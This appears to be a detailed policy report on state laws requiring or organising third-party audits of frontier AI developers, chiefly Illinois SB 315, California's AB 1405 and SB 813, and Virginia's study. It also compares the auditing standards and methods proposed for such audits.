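The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is weak evidence that the audit had been removed from the New York bill before the June vote. By September, SB 53 had lost its own audit, so an audit in the New York bill would have been an obvious difference between the two. Yet when the committee compared the bills again, it no longer mentioned audits. However, the new analysis still linked to the "A" print, and the staff may have deleted a paragraph that no longer suited their argument.

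The explanation for New York depends on when the audit requirement was removed. If legislators removed it before they voted, the later negotiations over Governor Kathy Hochul's signature did not cause its removal. If it was still in the bill they sent her, those negotiations are the most likely cause, and New York came closer to enacting an audit than California did.

### How the Illinois clause changed in eight days

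Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first AI amendment to SB 315, filed on 11 May 2026, contained an audit clause much like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, including the same four-part report. Her second amendment, filed on 19 May, rewrote the clause.

| Provision | 11 May | 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any "third party" | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
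| Auditing standard | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Findings on compliance | A detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, and any noncompliance identified | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations |
| Information about the audit itself | The lead auditor's signature | The signature, plus the staff, their conflicts of interest, the method and the information reviewed |
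| Protection of the developer's secrets from the auditor | No stated limits | The developer may restrict notes and copying, and require confidentiality and on-site review |
| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary |
| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | No right to sue under the act |

The new text was stricter about the auditor and more lenient towards the developer. Senate Republican leader John Curran correctly said that the first version would have let a company hire his next-door neighbor as its auditor. But that version would also have required the auditor to report any noncompliance she identified, while the later one lets her omit deviations she considers immaterial.

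The second amendment to the Illinois bill also allowed a federal audit to replace the state one. Under the first amendment, a developer could have followed a comparable federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, but it would still have needed the Illinois audit. The second amendment extended that option to the whole act, provided the federal standard requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

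The Illinois Senate passed the bill on 21 May with the audit clause worded as it was in the second amendment.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the changes followed recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. It didn't specify who requested which change. The Republicans probably asked for the competence rule, since Curran had complained about its absence. The emergency agency may have wanted the new disclosure statements and fees, because it has to administer the act and the fees will cover its costs. Anthropic had an interest in restricting what an auditor could copy, but so did every other developer. It is unclear who asked for the softer wording "substantially complied".

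The amendments rule out only private lawsuits under the act, so CNHI overstated their effect when it said they clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

### Who supported the bill?

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. According to CNHI, OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful, and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on the Illinois bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Neither company's reported comments mention the audit, so they show support for the bill but perhaps not for the audit itself.

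Anthropic had also supported SB 53, but apparently only the version without an audit. Its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes developers sending the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The September amendments introduced that arrangement, so Anthropic must have been writing about the bill after the audit had been removed. In the letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for putting the principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements. The Illinois bill it backed also required some verification by a third party.

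The Secure AI Project supported the audit itself, according to Schweikert. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified that three leading developers had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Those findings are a good reason to care whether companies follow their safety rules, but they also show that at least some companies already report alarming results without an outside auditor.

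In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen argued for acting before "a preventable catastrophe occurs". In committee, she compared AI with social media, which she thought legislators had left almost unregulated for too long.

Some supporters wanted the bill to require more. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told CNHI that people should see auditing as a foundation for accountability, not its upper limit. He called the bill a positive development but worried that its modest requirements could become the long-term norm.

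### What did opponents object to?

Most of the organized opposition came from trade groups. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, criticized the audit in committee. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress as opponents.

#### Cost

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. He said these companies would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists.

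This is a weak objection to the audit because the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies. If an audit cost $2 million, even the smallest company covered would spend about 0.4 percent of its revenue on it. A start-up could be covered if a much larger company controlled it, but the parent could presumably help pay.

Kudon's partial answer was that AI companies are growing so fast that $500 million "is actually not that much money". The act doesn't raise the threshold over time, so more companies will probably cross it, though they would still have $500 million in revenue.

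Business groups have also criticized revenue thresholds for covering too few companies. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that the focus on large developers left out others whose models posed a risk of catastrophic harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their argument that the bill should focus on the model's risk, whatever the developer's size. That would be a reasonable principle for a safety law, but it would cover some of the small companies that Kudon wanted to protect.

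#### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Kudon told CNHI that smaller companies that build on open models would typically meet the bill's definition of a frontier developer.

The definition leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. If one company trains an open model with twice the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a second company fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction more, the modified model is a frontier model because its total is above the threshold. But the second company is a frontier developer only if it "trains" the model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The natural reading is that it must supply that much computing itself, in which case Kudon's members would have little to worry about, though a court could read the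 definition differently.

Most start-ups would fall below the revenue threshold for an audit on either reading, though they might have to publish basic transparency reports. The risk is greater for large companies in other industries because the act counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. On the broad reading, a bank that fine-tuned an open model for its call centers might need a yearly audit of its plans for managing the risk of biological weapons, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

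The second amendment partly addressed the problem by stating that the original developer was not the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated company. It added that the unaffiliated company was a frontier developer only if it met the definition itself. Two days later, the General Assembly's fourth amendment deleted both sentences, with no stated reason. The deletion may matter most to companies that release open models, because they lost an explicit assurance that they would not be responsible for versions modified by others.

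#### A patchwork of state laws

Companies that operate nationally generally dislike following different rules in each state. Kudon argued that the audit requirement violated the principle that three states should follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI laws.

However, the Illinois audit doesn't conflict with the California or New York law. A developer can obey all three by publishing one framework and hiring one auditor. The complaint would become much stronger if other states required their own audits. An auditor might satisfy the Illinois ban on financial interests but fail the broader test of dependence in the pending Massachusetts amendment, so a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same records.

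Some supporters accept that a patchwork of state rules is undesirable but don't want states to wait for federal ones. Anthropic wrote in its letter on SB 53 that federal rules would be better, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the inconvenience of a patchwork could help by pushing the federal government to pass a single, stronger law.

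#### Missing auditors and standards

TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told senators on 20 May that the bill lacked national standards, certifications and clear regulatory guardrails. Edly-Allen had filed the rewritten clause the day before, so the new competence rule had not settled TechNet's concerns.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that firms able to do the work already existed. According to Schweikert, he had talked to House legal staff, and a working group of legislators had researched the market. He described a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, and said this was why "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights added that auditors and developers had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage people to develop standards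 and expertise.

Didech's reply addresses only the half of the objection about competence. Without agreed standards, two competent firms could still disagree about how much evidence is enough and which deviations are material. NYU Stern's reply also covers standards, but it is a prediction. If the profession has not agreed on standards by January 2028, developers will still have to hire auditors.

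### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Most of the organizations took similar positions in California and Illinois, so their views can't explain the different results. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and supported SB 315. TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress criticized both bills.

OpenAI complained about California's SB 53 in 2025 but testified for Illinois's SB 315 in 2026, even though SB 315 was more demanding. Anthropic also moved from supporting a bill without an audit to supporting one with an audit. Company support is therefore the outside factor that differs most clearly between the two states. It would have made it harder for trade groups to argue that audits were unworkable, since two of the companies that would be audited favoured the bill. But it may not have been decisive, because companies sometimes endorse a bill they expect to pass so that they can influence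 the details.

Similarity to existing laws probably helped win that support. Davis Wright Tremaine found that SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, and OpenAI said it supported the bill because it wanted a national standard. But this better explains why the bill as a whole was acceptable than why the audit survived, since the simplest way to match the other two states would have been to leave the audit out.

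The evidence that Illinois enacted an audit because it acted later is mixed. Didech's explanation depends on timing, because he said that capable auditors were now available. But Illinois gave the industry about 18 months after enactment, while California would have given it more than four years. If the supply of auditors had been decisive, California's audit should have been easier to keep. Legislators in 2026 may also have been more worried about the technology. CNHI mentions Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company said was too powerful to release publicly, and reports that legislators cited the lack of federal action. These are reasons to regulate frontier models, but they don't favour audits over other rules.

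Narrower coverage does little to explain why Illinois enacted an audit requirement and California did not. California's SB 53 ended up with the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois's SB 315. Legislators added the threshold in the same round of amendments that removed the audit, so they could have kept the audit for that smaller group of companies. Narrower coverage might help explain why SB 315 did better than Illinois's HB 3506, which had no revenue test.

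The governors may have mattered too, but the evidence is circumstantial. Newsom had already vetoed one frontier AI bill, so Wiener had reason to avoid another fight. However, the committee's analysis attributes the removal of the audit to opponents and doesn't mention pressure from Newsom. Governor JB Pritzker wrote that he looked forward to signing SB 315, but he wrote this on the evening of the House vote, when the text was already final.

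The amendments are better evidence. Curran, a prominent critic, objected on 13 May that anyone could serve as an auditor. Edly-Allen filed a competence requirement for auditors six days later, and by 27 May Curran was a chief co-sponsor. He may have had other reasons for signing on, but the sequence suggests that he wanted a better audit clause rather than a bill without one. Edly-Allen also gave developers another year, limited what auditors could copy, and allowed the report to leave out minor breaches. California's legislators had offered a long delay, and they dropped the audit when that wasn't enough.

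## Should a state approve the auditors?

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo audits, but no public body approves the auditor a developer chooses, and the state has no registry of auditors. A state could instead decide who may do the work, or at least list those who do. In 2026 California created a registry of AI auditors and a voluntary scheme for recognizing expert ones, while Virginia ordered a study of the idea. Neither state requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

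| Measure | Role of the state | Must developers be audited? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Sets rules for auditors but approves nobody | Yes | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registers auditors and sets rules of conduct | No | Unregistered audits banned from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Develops criteria for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs) | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
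| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Studies whether to create a framework for IVOs | No | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

Registration is the mildest form of approval, because an auditor only has to supply information and join a public list. A license is stricter, because officials must find the auditor competent before she can work.

### California's registry

The Assembly passed AB 1405 in June 2025, but a Senate committee stopped it from advancing that August, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025). The Government Operations Agency, which would run the registry, had estimated that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Legislators revived the bill in 2026, and it became law on 9 September.

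From 1 January 2029, the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model in order to comply with state law. The registry therefore isn't limited to frontier models.

To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and gives the agency its contact details, any relevant certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, and a short description of its services. It also submits its standard operating procedure, which must refer to any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The act sets no minimum qualifications, so someone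 with no relevant experience could apparently register.

The stricter rules apply when a registered auditor takes on a covered audit. Several of them fill gaps in the Illinois act:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's release procedure could not then audit it.
- Nobody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months may work on it.
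- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer until they have finished.
- The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least 10 years.
- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access.

The act also bars an auditor with any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The final text keeps the exception for reasonable audit fees. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own standards, so the accounting firm in the earlier example, which receives $12 million a year from the developer, would look to those standards first.

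An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, auditors could start negotiating for such a job the day after they finished the audit.

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate registered auditors reported for misconduct, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates accountants. A violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general, after the auditor has had a chance to fix or contest the problem. The act sets no fines, though removal could cost an auditor more than a fine would, because it could no longer do covered audits. Enforcement is weakest against people who never register. The act forbids them to audit, but its provisions on removal and referral apply only to registered auditors.

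Enforcement also depends on complaints. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. So the agency would probably learn of a careless audit only if an employee reported it. The act protects auditors' employees who report their own firm.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

SB 813, which became law on the same day, sets up a process for recognizing IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists its source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets safety outcomes and competing licensed organizations check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*,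 an account of a February 2026 workshop, credits Gillian Hadfield as a key architect of regulatory markets, the broader idea of having private bodies compete to do some of the regulating.

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers more legal protection. Private bodies would have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption might have protected developers sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A presumption lets a court assume a point in one side's favor, usually until the other side disproves it, so someone injured in an attack involving a certified model would have had a harder case to make.

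By January 2026, SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, a later version kept the commission and defined two kinds of audit. The first would have verified compliance with state law, and the second would have assessed a system under an "advanced safety standard". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the second kind of audit and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency.

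By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria and application requirements for designating an auditor as an IVO, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks a model poses, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO.

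The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria and report their findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will later report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". Under the act, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. Auditors don't have to seek designation either, although they will need to register under AB 1405 before doing covered audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the two California laws as creating a licensing process. That is too strong, because designation is optional and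 the registry has no entrance test.

The remaining legal benefit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, the clause gives some weight to having had an audit, whatever the auditor found, though the injured person could still point to a bad result. The clause has no effect until the agency identifies a standard.

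Developers now have less reason to volunteer than they would have had under the 2025 bill. But the change also removes the risk that a developer could gain legal protection by finding a lenient certifier, leaving the people it harmed to bear the losses.

Legislators elsewhere are considering the same model. Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a hearing, describes an Ohio bill, HB 628, under which verification would be voluntary. A federal draft would license IVOs.

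### Virginia's study

Virginia's legislators also scaled back their original proposal. As introduced, SB 384 would have let organizations apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for an IVO license, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The enacted version and its House companion, HB 797, order a study instead. Fathom (2026) announced on 13 April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the legislation, which passed 84–14 in the House and 40–0 in the Senate.

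The Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a body of the state legislature, must evaluate whether to develop a framework for organizations that check AI models or applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. Under the text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), it must consider:

- the risks from AI deployed in Virginia;
- whether there are measurable indicators of those risks;
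- existing standards for reducing them;
- current methods of judging whether those precautions work;
- how other states assess compliance with industry standards;
- what a framework would cost.

The questions about indicators and precautions concern adequacy, which the SB 315 auditor doesn't have to judge. Good answers could therefore be useful in Illinois too.

The commission could recommend doing nothing. It has to study licensing, and which agency could do the licensing, only if it first recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition therefore overstates the assignment when it says the legislature directed the commission to recommend licensing legislation.

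Legislators budgeted a modest $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In May, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science planned to have a university support the research, according to the work plan in its *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026). The study wasn't on the August agenda in the commission's *JCOTS Full Commission Meeting* (2026). The last meeting planned for the year was on 4 November, three days after the report was due.

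The Transparency Coalition's account of the Virginia law, published four days before the deadline, mentions no interim findings. The coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended.

### Would an SB 315 auditor have to register in California?

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so SB 315 auditors will often work for California companies. These auditors won't have to register in California in 2028, because AB 1405's ban on unregistered audits starts in 2029. After that, whether they have to register depends partly on what "state law" means in the bill's definition of a covered audit, because the bill doesn't define "state law".

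If the phrase means the law of any state, an SB 315 audit seems to be covered. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer needs at least some of those controls to comply with Illinois law.

In a California statute, "state law" more naturally means California law. Registrants under AB 1405 are asked to list the California laws under which they conduct covered audits, which supports that reading. An auditor who worked only under SB 315 would have no California law to list.

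But she might still need to register, because the definition depends on which law makes the *controls* necessary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and a developer will probably use one framework for both states. Suppose that framework requires a software lock that blocks untested releases. The developer needs the lock to comply with both laws, so an auditor who examined it for Illinois would also be assessing a control that California law makes necessary.

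A saving clause may exempt her. Under it, AB 1405 does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required under another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's ban begins in 2029, so the exemption would apply if the ban's starting date counts as an effective date and if "any other statute" includes statutes from other states. Both points are uncertain. The plural "dates" suggests that the 2029 date counts, but legislators who used "state law" to mean California law may have had only California statutes in mind here too.

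The auditor might not avoid the question by working from Chicago. She would be selling her services to a California company, which could require her under SB 315 to read sensitive records at its office.

An auditor working only under SB 315 probably doesn't have to register, but a cautious one might register anyway. The agency could settle the question by regulation.

If the California rules do apply, they could conflict with SB 315, which lets a developer forbid the auditor from copying or keeping materials. AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep for 10 years the documents that support her results, so she would have to refuse a contract that left her without them. This would strengthen her negotiating position, because she could explain that California law prevents her from accepting those terms.

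### Arguments for and against approval

Supporters of state approval hope it will improve audits and increase public confidence in them. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported AB 1405 and SB 813 together as a "thoughtful and durable framework". According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition told California legislators that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence in AI. But the comparison with financial auditing is a better argument for licensing than for California's registry, since accountants need a license and AI auditors will only need to register.

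A stronger argument for state approval is that the state could remove bad auditors. Under SB 315, no official can ban an auditor who signs careless reports, so she could move on to another client. The Transparency Coalition suggests that reputation can discipline auditors, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But that collapse came only after the harm had occurred. A registry could remove an auditor after a missed test that had harmed nobody, if someone reported it. SB 315 requires developers to publish audit reports, which could help people spot such cases.

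A registry could also prepare the way for an audit mandate. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". New York's pending bill would require audits and have the state accredit the auditors.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software trade group, also opposed the 2025 version. The Chamber's argument is strong against licensing, because an official can't test competence fairly without some idea of what a competent auditor does. It is weaker against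 rules of conduct, because a state doesn't need a technical standard to stop a consultancy from auditing its own work.

Approval also takes time. California's registry will open a year after Illinois's audit requirement begins. If Illinois had required auditors to be on such a registry, it would have had to postpone the audits or build its own registry faster than California.

Approval could also leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from. AB 1405 allows the agency to charge fees that cover its reasonable costs. If those costs were $5 million a year and 20 auditors shared them equally, each would pay $250,000, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit. The actual fee may be much lower, because the $5 million estimate was for the 2025 version of the bill and the registry covers auditors of many kinds of AI.

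Capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a greater danger when officials decide which auditors may enter the market. In SB 813's working groups, engineers from AI companies will help develop the criteria for recognizing the organizations that may audit their employers. Excluding these engineers would leave the groups without people who know how the systems work, and the safety experts in the groups provide some balance. But a company could favor criteria that suit an auditor it likes, or criteria so demanding that few new auditors qualify.

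At present, rules of conduct and the power to remove bad auditors look more useful than an entrance test. They address known problems, such as auditors reviewing their own work, without requiring officials to decide which methods are best. Illinois could adopt them without creating a registry by amending SB 315 to set the rules and let an agency ban auditors who break them. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency could recommend this in its first annual report on the act.

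## Are there auditors and standards for this work?

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no generally accepted auditing standards yet. Accountants have general standards for checking compliance with a law, and researchers have proposed methods for auditing AI developers. Several kinds of firm could do part of the work in 2028, but few could do all of it alone.

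### What the phrase means in finance

In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules. A board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes them for audits of private companies. For public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, writes the standards and inspects the auditors. The rules cover auditors' independence, how they plan the work, how much evidence they need, what they keep in their files and what their reports may conclude.

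Financial auditors rely on accounting principles, which tell a company how to prepare its accounts, and on separate auditing standards, which tell the auditor how to check them. For an SB 315 auditor, section 10 of the act and the developer's own framework set out what the developer should have done, but there are no agreed standards for how to check it.

Legislators probably meant whatever standards auditors come to accept for safety audits. They can't have meant the AICPA's financial rules literally, since these audits involve no financial statements. NetChoice, the trade association that opposed the bill, testified that no standard-setter, regulator or industry group had developed standards for them, and called the result "an impossible compliance burden", according to the blog anintent. An auditor could follow the general standards that accountants use for other compliance work, so "impossible"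 goes too far, but she couldn't be sure that a court would accept them as enough.

Public bodies could reduce this uncertainty. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should set standards for AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

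### General standards an auditor could borrow

#### Attestation standards

Accountants often report on matters other than financial statements, such as whether a company has complied with a law. In the United States they follow the AICPA's attestation standards, and many other countries use an international equivalent, ISAE 3000. An SB 315 auditor could use either to agree on the scope, judge where a breach is most likely, gather evidence and keep records. The auditor would read the documents and logs needed and question the managers and staff responsible, and could then give a formal conclusion on whether the developer had complied in all material respects.

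Under both sets of standards, an accountant may measure a company only against criteria clear enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions. A rule that staff must run a test before release would be clear enough, but a promise of "appropriate" security probably wouldn't be. The developer would then have to define "appropriate", or the accountant would have to exclude the promise from her conclusion. This would partly make up for the lack of a requirement in SB 315 that auditors report on unclear passages.

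The choice of standard could also affect the assurance level. ISAE 3000 allows either limited or reasonable assurance. The AICPA's standards do not allow accountants to give limited assurance on compliance with a law, so an accountant giving any assurance under them would have to gather positive evidence.

Neither standard explains how to recognize a competent test for dangerous abilities, or how to tell whether two versions of a model differ enough to need separate tests. Both are also accountants' standards, so a specialist evaluator that isn't an accounting firm could choose a different method, unless a court decided that these were the "generally accepted" standards the act requires.

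#### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to manage its AI work. A certifier reads the company's documentation, interviews the people responsible and can certify that the management system meets the standard. Anthropic is already certified.

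The standard overlaps most with SB 315 on internal controls. But it sets no threshold for help with biological weapons, and a certificate doesn't show that staff followed a particular rule before a particular release. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise certificates while keeping the underlying audit reports confidential. SB 315, by contrast, requires a published report.

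The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. The guidance is grouped under governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. An auditor could use it as a checklist when reading a developer's risk records and interviewing its managers. The auditor could report how the company's practice compared with the guidance, but not that the company had passed, because the framework has no pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001 is another generally recognized framework of this kind, although the Transparency Coalition calls the NIST framework the only one.

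#### The industry's own proposal

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a type of outside assessment closer to this work. A "confirmatory" assessor examines how a developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. She would mainly need the test records and access to the staff who ran the tests. In the earlier example, where staff ran the pathogen test a week after the model's release, she could confirm the score of 88 percent and might notice the date. She wouldn't check whether the company published changes to its framework on time or limited access to the model's weights, both of which an SB 315 auditor has to consider.

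### Two methods designed for frontier developers

Homewood and colleagues, writing in May 2025, set out three versions of a compliance review, which differ in cost and depth.

In the cheapest kind of audit, an accounting firm reads organization charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers, and might interview senior executives. It assesses the company against the framework as written. This could support a conclusion that the company has assigned responsibility for its rules, but it would provide little evidence about whether staff follow them.

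In the middle version, an accounting firm works with a specialist evaluator. They also read internal reports and approval emails, interview staff, and test a short list of specific controls. They could conclude that the release procedure existed and that the staff they interviewed described using it.

The most thorough version adds system logs, test results, walkthroughs and a full list of controls. One of the paper's sample controls is a safety meeting after each release, which an auditor can mark as held or not held. With this version, auditors could conclude that the controls worked in the cases they sampled.

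The researchers think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions in an initial review. SB 315's "detailed assessment" of internal controls would be hard to produce using the first version.

Interviews matter because some practices never appear in documents, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back. They may fear retaliation, think speaking up won't change anything, or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. The paper recommends that interviews be private and that managers clearly explain what staff may tell the reviewer.

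*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a broader kind of audit. Its scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) runs from 1 to 4. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors would read or test | Whom they would interview | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
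| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, written statements by the company and a few internal records | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, detailed safety documents, release decisions and past incidents | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | The company followed its release rule for this model |
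| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety and security | Anyone relevant | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus the computing hardware and tamper-evident logs | Staff, at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

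The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 looks too weak for SB 315. At that level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. According to the paper, they can't detect gaps between documentation and actual practice, and finding those gaps is the main reason for a compliance audit. The paper also acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. SB 315 doesn't specify an assurance level, so a developer could still choose AAL-1.

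An AAL-2 auditor could find the late test if her sample included that release. She would also check that the model she examined was the one the company had released, which could reveal that staff had tested a March version but released one from May. She would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving her. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-2 audits would be feasible by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. It considered the higher levels not yet feasible.

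*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even if its findings about the system it examined are correct. For example, an auditor might check the public chatbot and miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. The SB 315 audit partly addresses this because it covers the developer's duties on internal use of models. In other respects, the AVERI proposal goes well beyond the act, since it covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI and assesses practices against the best in the industry.

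The two papers agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent, because five researchers, including Brundage and Homewood, worked on both. Some of the other authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could become auditors. These authors have relevant experience, and also a stake in the demand for audits.

### What critics say about the methods

In the opinion article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues against a competitive market of licensed verifiers. He says companies would favor speed and low cost, as banks did before 2008, when they could take a risky loan package to a more compliant rating agency. He is criticizing the licensing model that Fathom promotes, not either of these papers, but a detailed audit method wouldn't prevent the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly accepts the point, since it would require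 someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

Critics also question the science of model evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

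This is a serious problem for an auditor who tests models herself, as she would at every AAL. It is a smaller problem for a compliance auditor who only has to establish that staff ran the test their framework required, because she could do that well even if the test was a poor guide to the model's behavior.

### Outside reviews so far

Homewood and colleagues reported that by May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* stated that, as of December 2025, the kind of auditing it proposed did not yet exist. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that developers' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

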